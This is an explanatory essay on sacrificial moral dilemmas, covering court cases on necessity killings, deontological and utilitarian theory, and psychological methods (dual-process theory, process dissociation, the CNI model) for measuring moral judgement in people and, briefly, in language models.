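# Legal framing, moral dilemmas and the judgements of people and language models

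## Trolley cases, court cases and the four things a frame can change

A sacrificial dilemma is a story in which harming one person, or a few, would save more people. Philosophers devised the best-known examples from the 1960s on, to work out when killing is wrong. Psychologists later used them to study moral judgement, and researchers now put them to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Courts have also dealt with real emergencies of roughly the same kind. The way someone presents a case is its frame. The same facts can be framed as a puzzle in ethics, a criminal case or a plain request for advice, and a person or a model may not give the same answer each time.

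### The standard cases and the two labels

In the switch case, which some papers call the bystander problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge onto the rails, which will kill him. In the transplant case, as described in Judith Jarvis Thomson's paper *The Trolley Problem* (1985) and reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Greater Good* (2011), a surgeon has five dying patients, of whom two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs and he declines. Thomson asks whether it would be "morally permissible for you to operate anyway".

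Each case trades one life for five. Yet the philosopher Guy Kahane notes in *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015) that many people think it permissible to pull the lever but wrong to push the man, and almost nobody accepts the transplant. Explaining that pattern is the original trolley problem. Kahane points out that Philippa Foot, who introduced the runaway trolley in 1967, and Thomson both took utilitarianism to be false. They were looking for the rule against harming that would sort the cases correctly.

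Utilitarianism, the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences for welfare. For Kahane, two features set it apart. It is maximising, so doing a fair amount of good is not enough if one could do more, and it is impartial, so a stranger's welfare counts as much as one's child's or one's own. On a simple count, five deaths are worse than one, whether the one person dies by a lever, a push or a scalpel. A utilitarian who refuses to operate on the young man must justify this by further consequences, such as patients losing trust in hospitals.

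Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better outcome. Immanuel Kant is its usual representative. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025), a study of how OpenAI's GPT models decide moral dilemmas, describes a strict version in which human dignity is absolute, so nobody may weigh one life against another, or against five. Many deontologists are less strict. Kahane stresses that their rules can conflict and give way, and many of them also think it better to save more people than fewer. A deontologist can therefore pull the lever but refuse to push, perhaps by appealing to double effect, the doctrine that separates harm one intends from harm one only foresees.

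Researchers who have to score thousands of replies usually rely on two crude labels. They call the reply that saves more lives utilitarian and the reply that keeps to a rule against harming deontological. These labels don't record people's reasons. Someone may pull the lever out of concern for all six people or out of indifference to killing. Some studies had reported a "utilitarian bias" in psychopaths, and Kahane remarks that it would be surprising to find an unusual concern for the greater good in them. Someone else may refuse to push because they think killing is wrong, because they fear prison, or because they doubt that a body would stop a trolley. There is a separate dispute about how well the labels fit the two theories.

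### What three courts decided

A court cannot leave such a case as a puzzle, and courts have not converged on one answer.

In July 1884 Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens, shipwrecked from an English yacht, were adrift in an open boat with a man named Brooks and a seventeen-year-old boy, Richard Parker. On 25 July Dudley and Stephens killed Parker for food. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker, the weakest, would probably have died before them. In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, five High Court judges unanimously held that this was murder. They reasoned that English law justified killing out of necessity only in self-defence against an attacker, and Parker had threatened nobody. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked, "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" He added that a defence of necessity would let the person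 who benefits from a killing decide that it was necessary. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment.

Engel and colleagues write that this court "outright adopted the deontological position". That description fits the result better than the reasoning, because Coleridge also argued from consequences. He worried that the defence, if admitted, might become a "legal cloak for unbridled passion and atrocious crime".

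*United States v. Holmes*, a Philadelphia case of 1842, needs more care because Engel and colleagues offer it as an example of common law jurisdictions that "openly embrace utilitarian principles". The Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)* sets out the facts. The American ship William Brown hit an iceberg in 1841, and passengers and crew escaped in a leaking, overloaded longboat. When the sea rose the next night, the crew threw sixteen passengers overboard but no sailors. A passing ship rescued everyone else in the morning. Alexander Holmes, the only crewman the authorities could find in Philadelphia, stood trial for manslaughter.

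According to the report of *United States v. Holmes*, Justice Baldwin told the jury that there is a "law of necessity" and described a peril so instant and overwhelming that one must either lose one's own life or take another's. Engel and colleagues rely on that passage. But Baldwin's example was two people who owe each other nothing and cannot both survive. It weighs one life against one, so it doesn't address whether saving more people justifies killing fewer. He then explained why the principle might not help a sailor. Sailors have a duty to protect passengers, even in an emergency. People on an equal footing must draw lots if there is time. Baldwin considered how many would live in only one remark, that enough seamen to handle the boat must stay aboard because otherwise everyone dies. The jury convicted Holmes after about sixteen hours and recommended mercy. Baldwin sentenced him to six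 months in prison and a $20 fine.

Holmes supports a narrow rule of necessity, limited by duty and fair selection, but it gives poor support for counting lives. *Slaughter of the Innocents*, by the legal scholar Edward Lyons (2013), errs in the other direction. It treats the two lifeboat cases as definitive confirmation that the common law had no defence for killing innocent people, although Baldwin's example of the two strangers plainly allows one. Coleridge mentioned an American decision, evidently Holmes, and thought its result correct but its ground "somewhat strange". He took that ground to be that the victims should have been chosen by ballot.

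The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) concerned a statute under which nobody had died. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a scare over Frankfurt in 2003, the German parliament had authorised the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if its hijackers meant to use it to kill people. The court declared the provision void because the federal legislature had no power to enact it, and because shooting down innocent passengers would treat them as "mere objects" in an operation to rescue others, which the guarantees of life and human dignity forbid. The judges rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, holding that a short remaining life has the same protection as a long one.

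Engel and colleagues cite the ruling as the model of a deontological legal order, and they are right about dignity. But its scope is narrower than summaries tend to suggest. The dignity objection does not apply to shooting down an aircraft that is unmanned or carries only the attackers. The judgment settles whether parliament may authorise the killing in advance. It contains no verdict on the minister or the pilot, and the Federal Constitutional Court expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway.

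Each of these disputes differs from the standard switch case. The lifeboat crews were saving themselves, whereas the person at the switch saves strangers. Parker and the passengers of a hijacked plane would probably have died anyway. Kahane discusses self-interest and inevitable death as reasons people may accept a sacrifice without any utilitarian thinking.

### Justified, or only excused

Dudley, Stephens and Holmes were all found guilty but punished lightly, a combination that moral dilemmas rarely allow. Criminal lawyers also distinguish acts that are justified from acts that are only excused. In the definition Lyons quotes from the official commentary on the Model Penal Code, calling conduct justified ordinarily means that it was right, or at least not undesirable. Calling it excused means that it was undesirable but that for some reason the actor is not to blame. Either defence leads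 to acquittal, so a "not guilty" verdict alone doesn't show whether the court approved of what the defendant did.

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) contains a defence of each kind. The institute, a private body of lawyers, adopted the code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Section 3.02, "choice of evils", is a justification. It covers a person who believes that breaking the law is necessary to avoid some harm, provided that

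- the harm avoided is greater than the harm that the law in question aims to prevent;
- no other legal provision deals with the specific situation; and
- the legislature has not plainly ruled the defence out.

Duress, covered in Section 2.09, usually counts as an excuse. It applies to someone who acts because of unlawful force, or the threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. A runaway trolley is not a threat of unlawful force, so duress would not excuse the person at the lever.

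A choice-of-evils defence might cover the switch case. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, as Lyons quotes it, applies section 3.02 to homicide and gives the example of someone who breaches a dike to save a town and drowns the people on a farm. Its drafters thought the "numerical preponderance" of lives saved should justify the act. Lyons calls the code perhaps the strongest legal authority in favour of such defences. But Hoffheimer (2007), in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states had refused to enact any general necessity defence, and judged the code's version to be "bad law almost everywhere". The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* provision follows the code closely but adds that the harm must be imminent. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* (2025) section has a similar defence but excludes every intentional homicide. Whether the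 defence is available in the switch case therefore depends on the US jurisdiction.

### The parts of a frame

Researchers use "framing" for at least four different changes, and a study that varies one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The first thing a frame can change is the story, which includes who is involved, how the death comes about and what is at stake. Moving from the lever to the push changes the story. It may also change facts that matter morally or legally, so a different answer need not be a mistake. Story changes can be small. Some of the 41 dilemmas that Engel and colleagues gave to GPT models were not trolley problems, so they added a closing condition such as "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients" to give every case the same choice.

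A frame can change the question without changing the story. Thomson asked what is permissible. Others ask what one ought to do, what one would do, whether the person who acted is guilty, or whether a parliament may authorise the act, as the constitutional court in Karlsruhe did in 2006.

A frame can also change the role or principle given to the respondent. An experimenter can tell a model to act as a judge or an adviser, or give it a rule to follow. In one condition, Engel and colleagues told the models that human dignity "precludes any kind of human dignity balancing". In another they defined the best decision as the one that saves as many lives as possible, and in a third they allowed the models to weigh dignity and the number of lives together. A legal frame may change the question, by asking what the law requires, or the role and principle, by telling the respondent to act as a judge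 and follow a given law, so two studies of "legal framing" may have varied different things.

The last thing a frame can change is the form of the answer. Respondents may have to choose yes or no, mark a point on a scale, or write freely, and they may or may not be allowed to decline. The intervention rate, meaning the share of answers that choose to act, depends heavily on how researchers treat abstentions, the replies that decline to choose. Suppose that of 100 respondents, 40 choose to pull the lever, 20 refuse to pull it and 40 abstain. The intervention rate is 40% if abstentions count as refusals and 67% if they are left out. Engel and colleagues count abstentions as refusals and treat unreadable replies as missing.

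### The switch case in four wordings

Keep the facts of the switch case fixed and vary only what follows them.

| Words after the facts | Question | Role or principle | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it morally permissible for a bystander to pull the lever?" | Moral permission | None | Yes or no |
| "I am standing at the lever. Should I pull it?" | What to do | Adviser | Open advice |
| "The operator pulled the lever and one person died. Is the operator guilty of homicide under this statute?" | Criminal liability | The statute | Guilty or not guilty |
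| "You are the judge. Decide the operator's case." | Whatever a judge must settle | Judge | A judgment, perhaps with a sentence |

The first wording is about permission and the second is about advice, although they look like paraphrases. Someone who thinks pulling the lever is permissible but not required can consistently answer "yes" to the first and "I wouldn't" to the second. The second wording also implies that someone is about to act on the reply, so an adviser may well ask whether there is time to shout a warning, which the puzzle rules out by design.

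The third wording changes far more. The act is over, its result is known, and the respondent is asked to apply a statute rather than give a moral opinion. Under section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, an operator who believed that the lever was the only way to save the five has a strong defence. Under the Kentucky section, the defence fails if the killing was intentional, and lawyers could argue about whether diverting a trolley onto someone is an intentional killing. Two readers with identical moral views could therefore correctly return opposite verdicts if given different statutes. The verdicts also do not match moral judgements neatly. "Not guilty" may mean that the operator did right or only that the operator is not to blame, and "guilty" may come from someone who would also have pulled the lever and thinks the statute is a bad one.

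The third wording also changes the story by replacing the bystander with an operator. A bystander has no special duty to anyone on the track, but an operator may have one, and the sailor's duty to his passengers was central in Holmes. An experimenter who wanted to vary only the question would write "bystander" every time.

The fourth wording assigns a role but supplies no law. The respondent has to guess the jurisdiction, and the rule in Dudley and Stephens is very different from the one in section 3.02. A judge can also convict and then be lenient, as Baldwin was, which the yes-or-no versions don't allow. The fourth wording also differs from the third in two ways, adding the role and dropping the statute, so a difference in answers could come from either change. To isolate the role's effect, one would keep the statute and the guilty-or-not-guilty format and add only the words "You are the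 judge".

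## Does moral theory support a clean opposition?

Most studies that vary the framing of a dilemma then classify the answers as utilitarian or deontological. The labels are harmless as shorthand for how many people survive under the chosen option. But researchers usually treat them as a guide to the respondent's moral outlook, which would require at least that the two families of theory disagree about the cases.

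Many of the stock dilemmas fail even that test. Kahane mentions one, from the earliest brain-imaging study, that asks whether it is appropriate to murder an annoying architect, which no utilitarian would recommend. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critical review of this research, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) report that five professional philosophers assessed a later set of dilemmas adapted from the same source. The philosophers found a choice between utilitarian and deontological options in only 45% of the "impersonal" dilemmas, which resemble the switch case, and 48% of the "personal" ones, which resemble the footbridge. The classic cases are a fairer basis for judging whether moral theory supports a clean opposition.

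### Why a deontologist can pull the lever

The trolley problem began with a runaway tram in Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver can only steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. Foot compared him with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless he punishes someone for a crime. The judge doesn't know the real culprit but could frame an innocent man and have him executed. In both cases, one person would die instead of five. Foot thought we would say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one, while most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

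The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation. Its central claim is that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions, all of which an act must meet:

- the act is in itself good, or at least indifferent;
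- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one; and
- there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Turning a lever is morally neutral in itself. The person at the switch wants the trolley off the main track and would be glad if the worker on the side track jumped clear, so they don't intend his death. The five survive because the trolley is diverted, and they would survive even if the side track were empty. Saving five lives is a serious enough reason to turn the lever. The footbridge case fails the third condition because the man's body stops the trolley. The transplant case also fails it, because the surgeon needs the young man's organs.

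An obvious objection is that the pusher needs only the man's bulk, and would be just as happy if he survived. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Foot mocked the objection with the example of potholers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth, who dynamite him and plead that they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces". But she admitted that it is hard to say how close a harm must be to one's aim to count as part of it. Warren Quinn's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something because the involvement is useful, rather than whether the agent intends the death. The pusher does this to the man on the bridge, but the person at the switch does not do it to the worker.

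In the same paper, Foot gave up double effect and proposed instead that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would be injuring one man to help others. This works well for the driver but less well for the bystander in the modern switch case, who injures nobody by standing still and so seems closer to the judge.

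Later deontologists found other grounds for letting the bystander act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes two. Some hold that redirecting an existing threat from many people to fewer is not the kind of killing that the rule forbids. Others hold that the rule forbids using someone's body, labour or talents without consent, and the bystander uses nobody. In Thomson's loop case, the side track bends back to the main one, and the trolley would still reach the five if the one man's body didn't stop it. The first ground still permits redirecting the trolley, but the second does not, because the bystander is now using the man. Deontologists also disagree about motives. If the bystander in the case without the loop pulls the lever because he hates the man on the side track, those who focus on intentions condemn the act, while those who focus on using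 people find it permissible, whatever they think of him.

Some deontologists reject pulling the lever. Elizabeth Anscombe, who held an absolute version of double effect, denied that it permitted anyone to turn the trolley, and Thomson herself argued in 2008 that a bystander should not turn it. The more common view is still that pulling the lever is permissible, so pulling it is very weak evidence of utilitarianism. Utilitarians think the bystander must pull the lever, whereas the deontological arguments for permission show only that he may, a difference that a yes-or-no question about permission misses.

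### Utilitarians who refuse and deontologists who kill

Even the footbridge case, which looks more promising, does not cleanly separate the two theories. Most deontologists forbid the push when only five lives are at stake, but some utilitarians can forbid it too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* distinguishes act utilitarians, who ask which action would have the best results, from rule utilitarians, who ask which rules would have the best results and judge actions by those rules. An act utilitarian surgeon can justify sparing the healthy man only by pointing to further bad effects of killing him. A rule utilitarian asks what would happen if a whole society accepted a rule that let surgeons kill for organs.

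The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), which covers rule utilitarianism and its relatives, explains why a blunt rule can be better than a subtle one. A rule with many exceptions is harder to teach, and it tempts people to think that their own case is an exception, which makes everyone else feel less safe. In the entry's toy example, a simple code is worth n once people accept it and a complicated code is worth n + 5, but teaching them reduces that value by 1 and 7 respectively. The simple code is therefore better overall, with a net value of n − 1 rather than n − 2. Similarly, a plain rule against attacking innocent people can be the best rule available even though following it sometimes results in more deaths.

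Critics reply that the theory must either collapse into act utilitarianism, by adding an exception wherever breaking a rule would do more good, or contradict itself, by valuing good results and then forbidding acts that would produce them. The difficulty of teaching so many exceptions answers the charge of collapse. The usual answer to the charge of contradiction is that maximising the good is not the theory's overriding aim, since it only selects rules by their results and judges acts by those rules. The encyclopedia entry concedes that this answer is less satisfying for anyone who came to the theory because they wanted the best results.

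Rule consequentialists usually add a rule that people must prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. In *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, Woollard (2022) discusses the worry that this rule is vague. This matters in the footbridge case, where it is unclear whether five deaths count as a disaster when the only way to prevent them is to kill.

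Even among act utilitarians, nearly all recommend following ordinary moral rules in everyday decisions rather than calculating, because people lack information, make mistakes and favour themselves. An act utilitarian could consistently say that pushing the man would be right but that she would not do it, because she has trained herself never to attack anyone.

Deontologists can approve of killing. In *Deontology*, Rawling distinguishes absolute constraints from threshold constraints, which no longer forbid an act when enough is at stake. A threshold deontologist might refuse to torture an innocent person to save two lives but agree to it to save a thousand. The threshold may be the same for every rule, or it may rise with the gravity of the wrong. Someone whose threshold for killing is a hundred lives applies the same rule when she refuses to push the man to save five people and when she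 pushes him to save a thousand.

It is hard to say why the threshold should be a hundred and not ninety. Any threshold also has strange implications for numbers just below it. If the number of people in danger is one short, it may become permissible to pull another person into danger, because killing an innocent person to save them all would then be allowed. These are problems for the theory, but people still think this way. Kahane expects that most people would push a man off a bridge to save a thousand others, or even dozens.

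The table assumes that five lives are at stake and that the act has no side effects.

| Theory | Switch | Footbridge | Transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Required | Required | Required |
| Rule utilitarianism | Depends on the best rule about diverting threats | Forbidden, unless five deaths count as a disaster | Forbidden, unless five deaths count as a disaster |
| Double effect, as most read it | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
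| Ban on using people | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Threshold deontology, threshold above five lives | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Threshold deontology, threshold of five or fewer | Permitted, perhaps required | Permitted, perhaps required | Permitted, perhaps required |
| Absolute ban on knowingly causing an innocent death | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

No column splits neatly into utilitarian rows and deontological ones.

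### Turning deontology into a ranking of outcomes

Some philosophers think that a consequentialist could reproduce any deontological row of that table, by a procedure they call consequentializing. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) describes the procedure as ranking outcomes by whatever the deontologist thinks makes an act right or wrong. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. A. Schroeder (2017) applies it to an absolute ban on lying, which becomes, roughly, the claim that each person should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Someone who always brings about the best outcome on that ranking will never lie.

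Suppose a bystander in the footbridge case counts each death as −1 and adds a penalty of −k if she herself kills someone as a means. Pushing the man scores −1 − k and standing still scores −5, so she refuses to push whenever k is greater than 4. In the switch case, the worker's death is not a means of saving the others, so pulling the lever scores −1 and she pulls it. Her choices match the doctrine of double effect, although she always chooses the option with the highest score. If the push would save N people, she pushes once N is greater than k + 1. A finite k therefore works like a threshold, and an infinite k works like an absolute ban on killing as a means.

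For the trick to work, each person's ranking must apply the penalty only to that person's own killings, which makes the rankings agent-relative. If a ranking penalized everyone's killings equally, it would require someone to kill one person to stop two murderers from killing one each, which deontologists forbid.

The main objection to agent-relative rankings is that they leave no single best outcome for everyone to aim at. Consequentialists have generally held that a good state of affairs is one that everyone has reason to bring about, no matter who does it. Much of consequentialism's appeal came from the thought that it can't be wrong to make the world as good as possible, and it isn't obvious that making it "best relative to me" has the same appeal.

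*Commonsense Consequentialism*, a review of Portmore's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also discusses a dispute about explanation. Two theories can agree on every verdict while only one of them explains the verdicts plausibly. A deontologist thinks pushing is wrong because of what it does to the man. On the converted theory, it is wrong because the resulting world ranks low for the pusher, which seems to reverse the order of explanation. Portmore answers that any plausible explanation will have a consequentialist form.

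The critics seem to have the stronger argument, since conversion keeps the word "consequentialist" but loses most of its original meaning. That doesn't help much with scoring questionnaires, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the project requires a converted theory to give the same verdicts as the original, or nearly the same, in every possible world. If that is achievable, no series of yes-or-no answers could distinguish a rule-follower from a maximiser with a suitable ranking of outcomes.

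### Kahane on what ordinary people are doing

Kahane's 2015 argument is about people who hold no moral theory. He starts from commonsense morality, in which, as in milder forms of deontology, rules can be overridden and the number of people who live matters. He thinks this is enough to explain why people accept a sacrifice.

Kahane argues that pushing the man would not make someone a utilitarian, even if it meant rejecting a rule against harming people. He points out that everybody rejects some moral rules, as liberals do with rules about purity, whereas a utilitarian rejects every rule that stands in the way of the best outcome. Research he cites found no correlation between rejecting such rules in sacrificial dilemmas and rejecting them elsewhere, for example about lying. He also doubts that people who accept the sacrifice have rejected the rule against harm. Most participants accept the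 sacrifice in some dilemmas and refuse it in others, which suggests to him that the rule still matters to them but is sometimes outweighed.

He then finds that people's answers lack a utilitarian's impartiality. Their answers depend on whether they would be sacrificing foreigners or compatriots, strangers or relatives, and they accept a sacrifice more readily when it also saves their own lives. Kahane and his colleagues found either no relation or a negative one between people's willingness to accept a sacrifice in the dilemmas and signs of impartial concern, such as willingness to give money to people in poor countries and identification with the whole of humanity.

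People also do not appear to be maximising. A utilitarian should be willing to sacrifice fifty people to save fifty-one, but Kahane thinks very few people would be. Most people who accept the standard sacrifice seem to regard it as permissible, while a utilitarian regards it as required. Finally, it takes no effort to see that saving five people is better than saving one. Kahane argues that if people do think hard about the footbridge, they are probably weighing a duty not to harm against a duty to rescue, which a utilitarian would not need to do.

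The evidence on partiality is the strongest part of Kahane's argument, because it draws on what people say and do both within and outside the dilemmas. The remark about fifty-one lives is a guess, though a very plausible one. The mixed answers prove less than Kahane suggests, because they would also appear if people followed cost-benefit reasoning in some cases and a gut reaction in others, which is roughly the theory he is attacking.

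### What the labels can still mean

One reply is that the labels describe answers rather than people's philosophies. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose team ran the first brain-imaging study of these dilemmas in 2001, uses the labels functionally. He calls an answer "characteristically" utilitarian if its most natural justification is an impartial weighing of harms and benefits, and characteristically deontological if its most natural justification appeals to rights or duties. The person who gives the answer need not have either justification in mind.

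If a researcher uses "utilitarian" only in Greene's sense, most of Kahane's evidence about foreigners and charity does not count against that use. But the researcher then cannot conclude from more "utilitarian" answers in some condition that people there cared more about general welfare. Greene's usage also fits the switch case badly, since a deontologist has a natural justification for pulling the lever.

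Another way to reply to Kahane is to accept his question about motives but dispute his answer. Even if accepting the sacrifice doesn't correlate with impartial concern, some people may push because they care about the five and others because they care little about the one. A count of answers alone can't tell these groups apart, but researchers have built tools for this, including process dissociation, the CNI model and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale.

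Some evidence comes from a choice that participants took to be real. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment by Dries Bostyn and colleagues, who put people in front of a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. After 20 seconds the five mice would receive a non-lethal shock, unless the participant pressed a button to divert it to the single mouse. 16% let the five mice take the shock, compared with 34% of people who only read about the choice. Participants' scores on earlier questionnaires did not predict what they did. The experimenters inferred that those who pressed the button acted from "a genuine concern for the greater good" rather than from antisocial tendencies or a lack of empathy.

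That may well be true, but they reached it largely by elimination, and ruling out callousness leaves several other motives possible. It also wouldn't count much against Kahane's view. He agrees that people care about how many are hurt, but denies that they care impartially and without limit. Sparing five mice at the expense of one doesn't test whether their concern is impartial or unlimited.

### The dual-process account and its critics

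Greene uses the labels modestly, but his dual-process theory is more ambitious. According to the theory, slow, deliberate reasoning tends to produce the answer that saves more people, and fast emotional reactions tend to produce the refusal. The thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong emotional reaction and the thought of pulling a lever does not, which is supposed to explain why people treat the two cases differently. If the theory is right, the labels correspond to a real division in how people think, regardless of what philosophers think of the moral theories.

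Quinlan and Cohen argue that researchers built this conclusion into their scoring. Researchers can infer the process from the answer only if they assume that people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same answer, and that neither ever produces an error. If half of a sample would pull the lever, the usual interpretation is that half the people reasoned one way and half the other, but the same split would appear if everyone had answered at random, or if everyone had reasoned like a utilitarian and half had made a mistake. Quinlan and Cohen make the same criticism of process dissociation and the CNI model.

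The data they review do more damage than the logic:

- In the 2001 study, brain activity differed between types of dilemma, but the study gave no sign that it differed between the people who accepted a sacrifice and those who refused.
- People in that study had seemed especially slow to approve of "personal" killings. When later researchers removed a few dilemmas in which almost everyone refused, the pattern no longer fitted the prediction.
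- A distracting second task made people slower to accept a sacrifice, as the theory predicts, but no less likely to accept it. A later study with over 1,400 participants found that neither distraction nor time pressure changed how often people accepted.
- Another team asked for an instant answer and then a considered one. In about 74% of cases people accepted the sacrifice both times, and in only about 11% did they move from refusing to accepting.

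The last result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that acceptance comes from slow reasoning correcting a quick refusal, because most people who ended up accepting had accepted immediately.

Parts of the critique go too far. Researchers don't need people's reasoning to be infallible. If one kind of reasoning only makes an answer more likely, the answer is still evidence of that reasoning, though noisier. Quinlan and Cohen also call the theory unfalsifiable while listing predictions that failed, and these claims are hard to reconcile. Their fairer complaint is that its defenders revise it too freely once the results are known. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, accepted more footbridge-style killings than healthy people did. Critics counted this against the theory, and Greene replied that the damage had removed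 the emotional reaction. His reading is reasonable, and it keeps emotion as part of why people refuse such killings, but it doesn't show that a separate utilitarian process leads people to accept them.

### Two people on a bridge

An act utilitarian would push the man off the bridge, and someone who accepts a ban on using people would not. But other utilitarians and deontologists can make the opposite choices. A utilitarian may refuse to push because she thinks everyone would be worse off in a society that let people shove strangers onto railway lines. A deontologist may push because he thinks that killing is wrong in itself but can be justified by a large enough benefit, and that saving five lives is enough. The standard scoring would record her as a deontologist and him as a utilitarian.

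## Measuring the two tendencies separately in people

Most studies give each respondent a single score, the share of sacrificial dilemmas in which they accept the harm. Someone who accepts it in 70% of cases counts as 70% utilitarian and therefore 30% deontological. If acceptance rises after a change to the experiment, researchers can't tell from this score whether people care more about the lives saved or less about the killing. Nor can they distinguish someone who cares intensely about both from someone who cares about neither, since both may score near the middle.

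### Process dissociation

*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) adapted a technique from memory research to separate the two tendencies. It paired each ordinary dilemma with a version in which the same kind of harm would do too little good to justify it. In one dilemma, a time traveller can kill the young Adolf Hitler to prevent the Second World War. In the paired version, the traveller can kill someone to prevent a kidnapping for ransom. A concern for consequences favours only the killing of Hitler, whereas a rule against killing forbids both.

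The method rests on a simple picture of how people answer. With probability U, a respondent goes by the consequences. Otherwise, with probability D, they follow the rule against harm. If neither consideration settles the matter, they accept the harm. The chance that they reject it is therefore

- U + (1 − U) × D in the paired dilemmas, where both considerations favour refusing; and
- (1 − U) × D in the ordinary dilemmas, where only the rule does.

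Subtracting the ordinary rate from the paired rate leaves U. Dividing the ordinary rate by (1 − U) then leaves D.

Suppose Anna and Ben each reject harm in half of the ordinary dilemmas, but Anna rejects it in 90% of the paired dilemmas and Ben in 70%.

| | Rejects, ordinary | Rejects, paired | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 90% | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83 |
| Ben | 50% | 70% | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.63 |

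They get the same score on the traditional scale, but process dissociation gives Anna a higher score on both tendencies. The two tendencies cancel out in ordinary dilemmas because a high D raises the rejection rate and a high U lowers it.

Conway and Gawronski then tried to change one tendency at a time. A distracting second task lowered only U, and a manipulation meant to increase empathy raised only D. The method also helps explain why psychopaths show the "utilitarian bias" that puzzled Kahane. *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, Conway's doctoral thesis, describes a later study in which people with more psychopathic and Machiavellian traits accepted more sacrifices because their D was lower, while their U was no higher than other people's.

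The scores are much less trustworthy for individuals than for groups. In *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020) gave nine of the pairs to 1,010 people and compared each person's scores on one part of the set with their scores on the rest. After the usual correction for shortening a test, the average correlation was 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Some of the pairs were also odd, yet the formulas give every dilemma equal weight. In the pair about abortion, about 74% of people accepted the supposed harm in both versions, perhaps because they saw no rule against it.

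Kunnari and colleagues also simulated 10,000 respondents who answered at random. Their U and D scores correlated with the traditional score in the same directions that Conway and Gawronski had taken as evidence of two distinct processes, so the arithmetic alone can produce that pattern. The arithmetic doesn't account for the experiments, in which a treatment moved one score and not the other. But many researchers correlate U and D with personality traits, and those correlations deserve considerable suspicion.

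### The CNI model

Every dilemma in the process dissociation set is about whether to do something harmful. Refusing always means doing nothing, so a person who simply dislikes intervening looks like a firm believer in rules. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017) by adding cases in which a rule requires action.

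In the transplant story, a surgeon can kill a patient for his organs, which a rule forbids. When the story is reversed, the surgeon can stop a colleague from doing so, which a rule is supposed to require. The stories also vary in whether the benefits of acting outweigh the harms, so each has four versions, and the six stories make 24 dilemmas.

The model has three parameters. The respondent picks whichever option has the better consequences with probability C. Otherwise, they follow the norm with probability N. If they do neither, they stay inactive with probability I and act with probability 1 − I. The equations below use R for (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), the chance of acting from a bare preference for action. The last column gives the results for C = 0.20, N = 0.30 and I = 0.50.

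| Norm on acting | Benefits of acting | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids it | Greater than costs | C + R | 0.48 |
| Forbids it | Smaller than costs | R | 0.28 |
| Requires it | Greater than costs | C + (1 − C)N + R | 0.72 |
| Requires it | Smaller than costs | (1 − C)N + R | 0.52 |

C is how much better consequences raise the rate of acting, here 0.48 − 0.28. N is how much the rate rises when the norm changes from forbidding the act to requiring it, here 0.52 − 0.28, divided by 1 − C. I measures whether people lean towards acting or not acting apart from these two influences, and 0.5 means no leaning. The standard switch and footbridge cases are in the top row, where all three parameters affect the answer at once.

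Substituting these equations into the process dissociation formulas gives U = C and D = N + (1 − N) × I, so the ambiguity is in D. A D of 0.65 could belong to someone with N = 0.30 and I = 0.50, or to someone with no regard for norms who stays inactive 65% of the time. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) state in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* that a preference for inaction also lowers U in dilemmas of this kind, but this does not follow from their own equations.

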